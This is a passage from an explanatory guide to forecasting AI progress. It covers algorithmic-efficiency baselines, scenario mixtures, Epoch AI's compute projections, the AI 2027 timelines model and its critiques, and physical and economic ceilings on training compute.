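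Her upward shading, however, explains less than a third of the gap on a log scale. If she had used the 16-month trend unchanged, her model would have projected a 13-fold improvement in algorithms over five years. The shading accounts for a factor of 3.6 and the choice of baseline for a factor of 18. Measured against Tadepalli's 2.5x a year, the shading's share of the error rises to about two fifths.

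Cotra disclosed the adjustment, gave her reasons and invited others to change the number, and Alexander acknowledges all of this. The defence is a good one on the direction of the adjustment, because other informed people leaned the same way. The hardware critique suggested being similarly conservative about algorithms, which would have made her forecast worse, and Epoch AI's staff made an adjustment of nearly the same proportion three years later.

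Cotra's reasoning is weaker on the baseline. Hernandez and Brown also reported shorter halving times for some transformers and some reinforcement learning systems, which are arguably more similar to a transformative model than an image classifier is. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained at the time that Cotra had spent her effort on the wrong parts of the model, and Alexander agrees.

The model's other weakness is that it treats algorithmic efficiency and the price of compute as single values instead of distributions. Marius Hobbhahn raised this objection, and it also appears in the hardware critique. The range of 2 to 3.5 years doesn't answer it, because that range reflects differences between anchors, not doubt about any one of them. Hobbhahn also correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than the model assumed, though he had two more years of data than Cotra.

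An explicit multiplier alone would not have been enough. If Cotra had applied Epoch AI's distribution to the 16-month trend, a rate of 3x a year would have had a probability of only about 1%, because the multiplier covers uncertainty about moving from one domain to another but not about the baseline. Epoch AI's own model also uses a wide interval for the baseline. Fitting a lognormal curve to that interval and applying the multiplier gives an 80% range of roughly 1.3x to 4.8x a year, with 3x just above the 75th percentile and Ho and colleagues' 6x near the 93rd.

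Forecasters still tend to use low estimates of algorithmic progress. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about 6x a year for modern models but uses 3x in its calculation. It multiplies this by 1.5x for hardware and 2.5x for investment, then rounds the resulting 11.25x down to 10x as a conservative figure. With 6x, the product would be 22.5x. A low rate is conservative in the sense that it avoids promising too much, but it is the riskier assumption for someone preparing for transformative AI to arrive early.

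## How should continuation, slowdown and acceleration be weighted?

Cotra used judgment to adjust each of her growth rates, then kept each rate constant up to a limit. A forecaster who suspects that a trend will change later can instead use a mixture of scenarios, but she must then judge both what each scenario looks like and how likely it is.

### Why a mixture differs from an averaged rate

Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to continued growth at 0.62 OOM a year and to the invented expert's slowdown to 0.40, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average rate is 0.51. A single bell curve around 0.51 with the same standard deviation has a 90% range of 0.43 to 0.59, which excludes both of the rates she believes in. The mixture has the same mean, but its variance also includes the distance between the scenarios:

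$$\sigma^2 = \sum_i p_i\left[s_i^2 + (\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2\right] = 0.05^2 + 0.11^2 \approx 0.12^2$$

Here pᵢ, μᵢ and sᵢ are the probability, centre and standard deviation of each scenario, and μ̄ is the overall mean. The mixture has peaks near 0.40 and 0.62, and a rate of 0.51 is about a fifth as likely as either. Two equally weighted normal curves of the same width produce separate peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. If each scenario had the widened standard deviation of 0.15, the peaks would merge into a single broad one.

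Averaging the two scenarios' growth rates gives a different forecast from keeping the scenarios as a mixture. For a target 2 OOM away, the averaged rate gives a wait of 3.9 years, while the scenarios give 3.2 and 5 years. Expected growth over five years is 350x at the averaged rate and 680x under the mixture, because the fast scenario contributes most of the mixture's expected total.

### Epoch AI's projection of training compute

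In 2022, Epoch AI projected training compute as far as 2080 using a mixture of two growth trends. It assumed that compute, which had doubled every 6 months in the deep learning era, would eventually return to the older pace of doubling about every 20 months, because spending on compute can't outgrow the economy forever. The timing of this return differed across three scenarios, depending on how fast computing gets cheaper and how much specialised chips help.

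| Scenario | Time for the cost of computing to fall tenfold | Fast trend lasts another | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | 8 years | 0.75 |
| Middle of the road | 7 years | 12 years | 0.20 |
| Bullish | 4 years | 18 years | 0.05 |

The weights were Epoch AI's best guesses, and it published the code so that readers could substitute their own. Each simulation drew a reversion date R from the mixture and estimated the two growth rates from resampled data. For the older rate, Epoch AI took the geometric mean of its fitted value and the rate implied by a 20-month doubling time, to narrow error bars that it thought were too wide for something as well established as Moore's law.

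The growth rate in year t is a blend of the fast and slow rates:

$$g^* = g_{\text{fast}}^{\,w(t)}\; g_{\text{slow}}^{\,1-w(t)}, \qquad w(t)=\exp\left(-\frac{(t-2022)^2}{2\,(R-2022)^2}\right)$$

The weight w starts at 1 in 2022 and falls towards 0. According to the accompanying text, it equals one half at the reversion date, but the printed formula gives e^(−1/2), or 0.61. With that formula, w reaches one half only after 1.18 times the stated period, which is 9.4 years in an 8-year scenario. At the reversion date, compute would still be growing 2.4x a year instead of the intended 2.1x. The discrepancy is small compared with the gaps between the scenarios.

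A simplified version with an abrupt switch shows the effect of the small weights. By 2040, compute grows by 6.6 orders of magnitude (OOM) in the bearish scenario, 8.3 in the middle one and 10.8 in the bullish one. The weighted average reversion date is 9.3 years after 2022, and a single path with that date grows by 7.2 OOM. The bullish path ends up nearly 5,000 times higher than this single path, so a forecaster who averaged the dates would miss this possibility.

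Growth in the published medians also slows less than the scenarios suggest. The medians rise by 2.8 OOM in the 2040s and again in the 2050s, whereas a 20-month doubling time gives 1.8 OOM a decade. Wide distributions around the three dates may explain part of the difference.

Epoch AI's median projection for the largest training run of 2025 was 10^25.9 FLOP, with a range from 10^25.3 to 10^26.1. It later estimated that Grok 3 and Grok 4, which xAI released that year, each used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 10^26.7. That is about six times the median projection and more than three times the top of the range, and it matches the bottom of the range projected for 2030.

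Different weights on the three scenarios could not have prevented this. Three years into the projection, even an 8-year reversion date lowers total growth by only about 0.05 OOM, so the median would have been nearly the same with no slowdown at all. The mixture included slowdowns at three dates but no scenario in which growth exceeded the deep learning trend. Its range covered uncertainty about the growth rates and the reversion date, but apparently not the scatter of individual models around the trend line. Epoch AI described the exercise as a projection of past trends, not its best guess, which is a better defense of the median than of the range's width.

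### The weight on acceleration in AI 2027

Acceleration had a large weight in the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when an AI company would have a *superhuman coder*, a system that does all the coding work of the company's best engineer much faster and more cheaply. In the simpler of its two methods, the time horizon at 80% success starts at 15 minutes in March 2025 and first doubles in 4.5 months. It then follows one of three paths, in which each further doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the same time, or 10% more.

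If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one takes a fraction α less time, n doublings take

$$t_n = T_0\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}$$

Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of about six working weeks (10 doublings), while Lifland thought it needed a horizon of ten working years (16.3 doublings). The last two columns show the formula's results for those thresholds, without the model's other adjustments.

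| Growth of time horizons | Lifland's weight | Jurkovic's weight | Months to six working weeks | Months to ten working years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster than exponential | 45% | 40% | 29 | 37 |
| Exponential | 45% | 50% | 45 | 73 |
| Slower than exponential | 10% | 10% | 71 | 168 |

With Lifland's weights, the median is in the exponential row, at 73 months. Moving six percentage points of weight from exponential to faster growth would cut the median to 37 months. Medians of mixtures jump like this when the scenarios are far apart and one of them has a weight close to a half. In the full model, the other inputs vary too, which smooths the jump.

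In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, criticizes the weight on faster growth. titotal points out that however large n becomes, tₙ never exceeds T₀/α, which is 45 months here. The horizon therefore becomes infinite before 2029, whether it starts at 15 minutes or at a nanosecond. Lifland and Jurkovic had fixed α at 10% without any uncertainty, although it was among the most influential numbers in the model.

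titotal also found the evidence for acceleration thin. Horizons had doubled faster since 2024, but that could be a one-off gain or a move to a new, faster exponential. Lifland and Jurkovic had also argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training, which would supposedly strengthen the case. titotal showed that a shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it really is, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument. To show how little the data could settle, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 points. Both fitted closely, but by 2030 one had reached infinity and the other a horizon of a few months.

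The model contained more acceleration than the 45% and 40% weights show, because it also assumed that AI systems would increasingly speed up AI research. It applied this assumption to all three paths, so even the "exponential" one curved upwards.

### What the reply conceded

The AI 2027 team accepted several corrections but defended the weight on faster-than-exponential growth, and said that 45% had been too low. Its main argument is that an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, because horizons are measured in human working time. If such an AI is possible with finite compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The team added that very long tasks use the same skills repeatedly, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from one year to two may be easier than going from one hour to two.

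titotal's objection to infinite horizons carries less weight against a measure defined by human performance. But the team's argument establishes only that growth must accelerate eventually. It does not show that acceleration begins within the next ten doublings, which is what the 45% needs. Lifland's own intuition was that the effect becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months. On that view, the model's curve accelerated too early.

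The team also replied that if the ease of doubling depends on how capable AI already is, a forecaster who starts from a much shorter horizon should also start from a longer doubling time. That is reasonable, but the code had not included this adjustment.

The largest correction was to how much AI speeds up research. At the halfway point to a superhuman coder, the pace of research was multiplied by 3.06 in the code instead of the 1.87 Lifland had intended. Lifland and Jurkovic say this error moved the median by about nine months. With all the fixes and some further improvements, Lifland's median from this method went from August 2027 to November 2029, and his probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

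### From three scenarios to a continuous range

In December 2025 the team replaced the model with the AI Futures Model, which uses one continuous input instead of separate weights for the three kinds of growth. This input is the ratio of the growth in effective compute needed for each doubling of the horizon to the growth needed for the previous doubling. Ratios above 1 represent slower growth and ratios below 1 represent faster growth, so the forecaster no longer has to choose between a 10% acceleration and none. At the median ratio of 0.92, the horizon becomes infinite after the equivalent of 12.5 initial doubling times, compared with 10 in the old model.

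The new model also accounts for one cause of slowdown by projecting slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff. This made its forecast about a year later than the old model's. The choice between exponential and faster growth still mattered a lot. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, reported that a purely exponential trend, with his other settings unchanged, would delay full automation of coding from 2029 to 2034. With a doubling time of four months, even the exponential trend reached that point in 2030.

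Kokotajlo expected growth to slow at around that time. He thought the fast pace since 2024 came from scaling up reinforcement learning, and that this would speed up growth less once it took up most of the training compute. But new models stayed on the fast trend, and in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), three months later, Kokotajlo cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, the point at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had also lowered the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, so the faster trend accounts for only part of his change. His explanation may still be right, but identifying a plausible cause of a slowdown doesn't tell forecasters much about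 when it will happen.

Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project made its forecast a weighted mixture of methods, including extrapolations of time horizons, AI companies' revenue, and *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The project gave uplift the most weight, partly because its growth seems closer to exponential, so the dispute about acceleration matters less. Kokotajlo's simple version starts from an uplift of 2x, assumes that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and requires an uplift of 20x. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

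All three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weak confirmation, since the same people guessed the inputs to all three and acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. One of them, Brendan Halstead, thought the combined model was too confident. It gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%. Reserving some probability for futures that none of the scenarios cover is a sensible last step for any mixture.

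### Reality at 65% of the scenario's pace

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the pace predicted in its AI 2027 scenario. That figure is based on category averages. Using individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group later put the pace at 70% to 90%.

Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of a curve that the team had drawn wrongly and circulated with the scenario. The 1.04 figure is weak evidence about whether the weight on acceleration was right, because the competing curves are still close together. Starting from the same horizon and a doubling time of 4.5 months, the accelerating curve is 8% above the exponential after nine months and 1.8 times as high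 after 18. By comparison, METR's interval for a single model, Claude Opus 4.5, spans a factor of more than four. The curves separate clearly only after about 27 months, in mid-2027, when the accelerating curve is 6.5 times as high as the exponential.

### If compute growth slows

A slowdown scenario needs a size as well as a probability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive one for time horizons. They assume that the horizon Y depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. Ideas may get harder to find, so in the long run algorithmic quality grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute, where λ measures the returns to experiments and β how quickly ideas get harder. If training and experiments keep constant shares of total research compute K, then

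$$\frac{d\log Y}{dt} = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)\frac{d\log K}{dt}$$

where γ is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1% more effective compute. From 2019 to 2025, horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, which implies that γ is constant too. Halving the growth of compute then halves the growth of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in size. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in log horizon within families and benchmarks, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently each model used its compute. But the line flattened somewhat at the top, and they don't regard the test as decisive.

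Under OpenAI's own spending forecasts, compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, a one-month horizon at 50% success is projected to arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longer at 80% because that milestone comes later, so more of the remaining growth happens at the slower pace.

The timing of a slowdown can matter as much as its size, so an estimate such as "30% slowdown" leaves out much of the information if it has no date. Suppose compute growth falls from 0.62 to 0.40 OOM a year. By the proportional rule, METR's doubling time since 2019 would rise from 196.5 to 305 days. If the change had come in November 2025, the forecast date for a time horizon of one working month at 50% success would have moved from July 2028 to January 2030. If the change comes two years later, the date moves only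 to December 2028.

The result depends on two assumptions. Whitfill and colleagues treat compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, which rules out a *software-only singularity*, where AI systems that do AI research speed up their own improvement without more hardware. They also assume that horizon growth follows compute growth, but horizons have grown faster since 2024 without a comparable jump in frontier compute. Something other than total compute probably drove part of that growth, and that part may not slow when compute growth does.

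### Slowdowns that people choose

In 2026 AI companies paused some of their training, and there were public calls to pace the development of the most capable models. A trend fitted to earlier years contains almost no information about such decisions, so forecasters have to estimate their probability using judgment about companies and governments.

Published forecasts mostly exclude government or self-imposed slowdowns. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed neither would happen, so their 10% weight on slower growth doesn't cover them. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in 2026 that it had been unclear on this point, and its forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. A reader who wants an unconditional forecast has to account for a possible slowdown herself. If the conditional forecast gives a 50% chance of an automated coder by mid-2028, and she thinks there is a 20%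 chance of restrictions strict enough to prevent that, her unconditional estimate is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%.

A forecaster needs to decide how a pause would affect the trend. A two-month pause in all work on a model delays every later milestone by two months but doesn't change the growth rate. A lasting cap on training compute lowers the rate, so the delay keeps growing. If developers keep buying chips and running experiments during a pause in large training runs, they may make up some of the lost time afterwards.

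### Setting the weights

One way to set a weight is to derive it from a cause that has its own uncertain input. *Returns to software research*, r, measure how strongly further research effort improves AI software once AI does the research. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* puts r between 0.4 and 3.6, spread evenly on a log scale. The probability of acceleration follows:

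$$P(r>1)=\frac{\ln 3.6-\ln 1}{\ln 3.6-\ln 0.4}\approx 0.58$$

This matches the stated figure of about 60%. The range for r is also a judgment, but critics can dispute each end of it separately, which is easier than disputing a 60% given on its own.

The frequency of past trend breaks can be used to check the weight given to continuation. Epoch AI's compute record goes back to the 1950s and has roughly two major breaks, around 2010 and 2018, or about 3% a year. Counting only the deep learning period gives one break in 14 years, or 7% a year. METR's time horizons have had one apparent break in about seven years, or 14% a year. Over a five-year forecast, these rates imply a 14%, 30% or 53% chance of at least one break. The range is wide because each rate is based on only one or two events, which analysts identified only afterwards. The two most recent breaks went in opposite directions, so they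 don't show whether the next one will be a slowdown or an acceleration.

An old rule of thumb is that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. In its usual form, the chance that a trend of age T survives another s years is T/(T + s). By this rule, the trend in frontier compute since 2018 would have an 8/13, or 62%, chance of lasting another five years. The rule leaves out everything known about causes, so it is best used to check a weight derived by another method.

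The forecaster must also decide whether to draw the scenario once for each simulated path or allow a change in any year. AI 2027 drew it once, so each path either accelerated from the first day or never did. The table compares two ways of modeling a fall in compute growth from 0.62 to 0.40 orders of magnitude a year: a single 30% chance at the start and a 7% chance each year.

| | One draw at the start | 7% chance each year |
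|---|---|---|
| Slow growth in all five years | 30% | 7% |
| Trend intact after 5 years | 70% | 70% |
| Trend intact after 20 years | 70% | 23% |

A single draw suits uncertainty about the present, such as whether growth has already slowed without the data showing it yet, while a yearly chance suits future events, such as an electricity shortage or a new training method. The forecaster can use both when several causes are possible.

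The same distinction weakens the case for AI 2027's treatment of acceleration. A 45% chance of acceleration over ten doublings corresponds to about 6% per doubling. The ten doublings take 45 months without acceleration and 29 months if it begins immediately. If it begins after the fifth doubling, they take 41 months, which saves only a quarter as much time. Lifland has said that it would be better to model a chance of acceleration after each doubling than to make one draw at the start. That would also have fit his view that acceleration sets in at longer horizons.

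Scenario weights should change as results arrive. If the trend continues at 0.62 orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, compute will grow by 1.24 OOM over two years, compared with 0.80 OOM under the expert's slowdown. Suppose the measured frontier typically misses its trend by 0.2 OOM, and growth over the two years is exactly 1.24 OOM. Bayes' rule then raises the weight on continuation from 50% to 92%. After only one year on trend, the weight would have been 65%.

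## Where do physical and economic limits cut off a trend?

The cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5x a year. At that pace, starting from the $61 million that Epoch AI estimated for 2023, a single run would cost more than the world's entire 2023 output, about $117 trillion, by the middle of the 2030s. Growth in spending therefore has to slow, whether or not regulation ever slows it. The forecaster has to judge how far below $117 trillion the ceiling lies and what to do with the part of her distribution above it.

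### Three ways to apply a ceiling

*Truncation* deletes every value above the ceiling and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. *Censoring* moves the probability above the ceiling to the ceiling itself. Under *saturation*, growth slows as the quantity approaches the ceiling, so the quantity never crosses it.

In the widened running example, compute grows by 3.1 OOM over five years, with a standard deviation of 0.75. Suppose the ceiling is 4 OOM, or 10,000x. Without the ceiling, 11.5% of the distribution would lie above 4 OOM.

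| | Mean, OOM | Median, OOM | 95th percentile, OOM | Chance of more than 3.5 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 3.10 | 3.10 | 4.33 | 30% |
| Truncation | 2.94 | 2.99 | 3.85 | 21% |
| Censoring | 3.06 | 3.10 | 4.00 | 30% |
| Saturation | 3.01 | 3.07 | 3.95 | 26% |

Truncation lowers the chance of passing 3.5 OOM by nearly a third, although the ceiling is well above that level. Truncating is right only if the deleted values were never possible, like a negative price. If developers would have reached 5 OOM but an electricity shortage stopped them at 4, the outcome is 4, and censoring is the right operation. Truncating would treat strong demand for compute as evidence of slow growth.

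### The caps in Epoch AI's 2023 model

In its 2023 timelines model, Epoch AI truncated growth rates and let quantities saturate. If v is the value on the uncapped trend and l is the ceiling, the model uses

$$\kappa(v,l) = l\left(1-e^{-v/l}\right)$$

When the trend is at a tenth of the ceiling, the function returns 95% of the trend value. It returns 63% of the ceiling when the trend reaches the ceiling, and 95% of the ceiling when the trend is at three times the ceiling. A cost trend that nearly triples every year goes from the first of these points to the last in about three years.

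The model caps spending at a share of gross world product, and the 80% interval for that share runs from 0.0137% to 1.46%. The last column of the table below shows when each trend would reach its ceiling at the model's median growth rates.

| Capped quantity | Median ceiling | 80% interval | Trend meets ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one training run | $165 billion | $16 billion to $1.7 trillion | 2030 (2028–2032) |
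| Gain from better algorithms | 5.2 OOM | 2.2 to 12 OOM | 2041 (2030–2067) |
| Gain from chip specialisation | 250x | none, a fixed value | 2046 |

The upper end of the spending interval is about 100 times the lower end, but the trend reaches it only four years later. The difference matters more once spending hits the limit, because it then grows only as fast as the world economy, at about 2% a year.

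The caps have little effect on the model's median date for transformative AI, 2029, because trend spending in that year is about a fifth of the median ceiling and the saturation function lowers it by only a tenth. They matter more for later dates. The probability of transformative AI rises from 57% in 2030 to 85% in 2050, then by only six points over the next fifty years. Epoch AI warns that extrapolative models can overstate the chance of very long timelines. The spending cap is a plausible reason, since world product in the model grows at the same rate however useful AI becomes. If AI sped up growth, the world could afford larger training runs.

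A forecaster who updates a growth rate should also revisit its ceiling. If algorithms have improved 3x a year since 2022, the total gain had reached 2.2 orders of magnitude (OOM), the bottom of Epoch AI's interval for the ceiling, by late 2026. In that case the ceiling can't be lower than 2.2 OOM, so the forecaster should truncate the ceiling's distribution there. Removing the lowest tenth of the distribution raises its median from 5.2 to 5.6 OOM.

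The cap on chip specialisation comes from a precedent. Google's first TPU, a chip designed for neural networks, was 15 to 30 times faster than contemporary GPUs, and a later version added roughly another factor of ten. The published equation for chip speed is

$$H_t = E_t \cdot 10^{\max\left((t-2022)h,\ \log_{10}250\right)}$$

where Eₜ is the projected speed of a top GPU without further specialisation and h is the yearly gain from specialisation, in OOM. The "max" looks like a misprint for "min". As printed, chips would get the full 250-fold gain immediately and go on improving past it after about 24 years.

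Epoch AI's starting value supports that reading. The value for 2023 is 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, or 2 × 10²¹ operations over the life of a $5,000 chip. Over three years, that averages 2 × 10¹³ operations per second, roughly the speed of a GPU of the time. Using "max" would make the figure hundreds of times higher.

A second equation has a similar slip. The text gives a chip's working life as 1.2/(r + 0.1) years, where r is the yearly growth in speed, so a chip lasts 3 years when r is 30% and 12 years when speed stops growing. The equation instead uses 1 + r, the ratio of one year's speed to the previous year's, which shortens those lives to about 10 and 13 months. Anyone rebuilding the model should check both equations against the code that Epoch AI published.

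### Cotra's logistic curves

According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra also used smooth ceilings, modelling the price of compute, spending and algorithmic progress as logistic curves, which start out exponential and level off. In her model, hardware gains per dollar stop at 6 orders of magnitude by 2100, half the gain of the previous 60 years. Algorithmic gains stop at 1 to 5 orders of magnitude, so her most generous case is close to Epoch AI's median.

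She capped spending on a training run at 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She compared this with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which each took about 0.5% of American GDP for four years, and argued that AI would be more valuable. American GDP was about $27 trillion in 2023, so her cap would be about $270 billion, which is around the 60th percentile of Epoch AI's distribution. The cap could be too high as a central estimate because it assumes that a government contributes or that one company becomes extraordinarily rich. Epoch AI's interval gives some weight to the case where neither happens.

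A logistic curve that starts far below its ceiling bends slightly earlier than Epoch AI's function, reaching half of the ceiling when the exponential trend would have reached all of it. The choice of curve matters far less than whether it is applied to the quantity itself or to its logarithm. Suppose the ceiling is 6 orders of magnitude and the trend has reached 3. Epoch AI's function leaves the 3 almost unchanged when applied to the quantity itself, because the ceiling is still a thousand times higher. When applied to the logarithm, it returns 6(1 − e^(−0.5)), or 2.4 orders of magnitude, which lowers the forecast by a factor of about four.

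The economic caps may soon be tested. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a page of its recent findings, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, or close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. At its current growth of 4x a year, this spending would pass the median cap of $165 billion in about a year. A single training run takes only part of that money, so its cost would stay below the median cap, but it is no longer far from $16 billion, the bottom of the interval.

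### How small can a transistor get?

Physical limits are firmer than economic ones, at least for a given technology, because economic limits are guesses about what people will pay for. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* argues that if the leading AI companies are short of time rather than money, the compute they train with should grow with the peak speed of their chips. A limit on transistors would then directly slow the growth of training compute.

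In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu estimated such a limit in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*. They fitted data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all the progress. They then extended both trends until each met a limit.

The model's limit on transistor size follows a distribution with a median of 1.5 nanometres and almost no probability below 0.7 nanometres, which is close to the size of a silicon atom. Once transistors stop shrinking, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors in each, so the second limit is the minimum number of transistors a core needs. The model censors each simulated path by setting any value past a limit to that limit. The median dates for reaching the two limits are 2030 and 2033, and performance levels off at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second.

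The data on 1,948 GPUs mainly determine when the paths flatten. The height of the plateau depends heavily on the two distributions set by judgment, so a longer dataset would do little to reduce the uncertainty about it.

Epoch AI converts the plateau into 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar over a three-year life. That figure appears to be the output of a whole chip, not divided by its price. Dividing by $5,000 gives 2 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10¹⁹. This corrected ceiling is thousands of times lower than Cotra's, which is 6 OOM above her original 10¹⁷, or 10²³, unless specialised designs or cheaper manufacturing close the gap. Without the correction, the two ceilings seem to agree. In a LessWrong discussion of *Predicting GPU performance*, the developers said they had wanted to forecast performance per dollar but found prices too hard to estimate.

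The plateau also applies to 32-bit arithmetic without the special circuits that AI training uses. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2024, already performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16 bits and twice that at 8, so AI developers had reached the top of the plateau range by using less precise numbers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) calls continued gains from lower precision implausible and finds that counting them nearly doubles the estimated rate of progress. If each halving of the bits doubles the speed, going from 16 bits to 4 gives a factor of four, and going from 4 bits to 1 could give only another factor of four.

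The model also leaves out stacking circuits in three dimensions. AMD's MI300A processor already uses a form of it, as IEEE Spectrum describes.

### Power, chips, data and latency

For forecasts to 2030, supply constraints matter more than physical limits at the atomic scale. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by the end of the decade. If training compute kept growing 4x a year, the largest run at that point would take 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

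| Constraint | Largest run in 2030, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Latency limits training runs because they process data in batches, one after another, and each batch takes a minimum time no matter how many chips share the work.

The power estimate shows how much a supply limit depends on judgment. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B required 27 megawatts. A run 5,000 times larger would need 135 gigawatts with the same methods, but Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to halve the power needed, and runs to last 3 times as long. Those changes lower the requirement to about 6 gigawatts, compared with a central estimate of 8 gigawatts for what the best-supplied American company could obtain across several sites.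 The requirement would be 34 gigawatts without the savings from 8-bit arithmetic and longer runs, neither of which a developer can repeat for long. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports a later Epoch AI projection that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 will need 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion. Epoch AI also expects power to run short before chips or money.

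The lowest of the four limits decides the outcome, and the lowest of several uncertain limits tends to be lower than any one of them. Treat each range as the 80% interval of a normal curve on the log scale. Power alone then has a 50% chance of allowing 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If the limits are independent, the chance that all four allow it is

$$0.50 \times 0.80 \times 0.82 \times 1.00 \approx 0.33$$

and the median of the lowest limit is about 1 × 10²⁹. Epoch AI did not assume independence. It fitted curves to its guesses for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of each input and linked some of them, for example with a correlation of 0.5 between growth in power capacity and growth in chip production, because anyone who invests heavily in one will probably invest in the other. Links like that bring the chance of meeting all the limits back towards 50%. Others reduce the damage when a limit binds: if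 chips improve slowly, developers will probably train for longer.

Supply limits also grow, but more slowly than the trends they cut off. Epoch AI expected GPU production to grow by 30% to 100% a year, so the limit for 2032 is well above the limit for 2030. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, and world capacity has recently grown 2.6x a year. If the three companies' compute grew 5x a year, they would be using all the world's capacity within 1.8 to 2.5 years, during 2027. They won't get all of it, so supply pressure should appear before then, or they will have to slow down.

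Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* considers it feasible that the main trends will continue until 2030, and lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a deviation. *Slowdown After 2028* expects training compute to grow 3 to 4 times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that progress like that of the six years after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years. The slowdown is nearly the same if spending is capped so that budgets grow only as fast as the economy. With compute per dollar growing 1.49x a year as chips get cheaper, and the economy growing about 2%, training compute would grow by 0.18 orders of magnitude a year, almost four times slower than the recent 0.70.

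### Limits that gave way

Past predictions of limits on computing are a reason for caution about all of these numbers. Engineers had warned that processor speeds would stop keeping up with Moore's law, and around 2005 they did. But that limit applied to one way of building processors, and the compute used for AI grew faster than before once researchers moved to GPUs, which do many calculations at once.

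Training data is a more recent case. Epoch AI found a ceiling of 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP when it counted only text on the indexed web, which is below where the trend would be in 2030. Adding images and video raised the top of the range to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Epoch AI left out data generated by AI models, which might remove the ceiling but roughly double the compute needed for a run.

Forecasters sometimes choose a reasonable ceiling for a trend but misjudge when the trend will reach it. *Transformative AI and Compute* reports that in 2018 Ryan Carey extrapolated spending on the largest training runs towards 1% of American GDP and expected the trend to end in 3.5 to 10 years. The early end of that range passed in 2021 or 2022, and in 2023 the largest run still cost less than a thousandth of 1% of GDP.

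For these reasons a ceiling needs its own distribution. If the fixed ceiling of 4 OOM in the running example is replaced with one centred on 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the ceiling binds in 16% of cases instead of 11.5%, because it is sometimes lower. There is also a 6% chance that growth exceeds 4 OOM, which the fixed ceiling ruled out. A ceiling far above the range of interest has almost no effect. One at 6 OOM would affect fewer than one draw in 10,000. Latency has almost as little effect on the 2030 calculation, so refining the power estimate would be more useful than refining the latency estimate.

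A distant limit matters if growth feeds on itself. In Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), accelerating progress slows only near the limit of what software can do, so the assumed distance to that limit largely determines the total gain. Davidson estimated part of this distance by asking various people how far efficiency could rise above that of the human brain, then having others review the answers. He accepts that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in the simulations. A wider range would put more probability on both very large and small gains.

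### Does a forecast based on Moore's law assume its conclusion?

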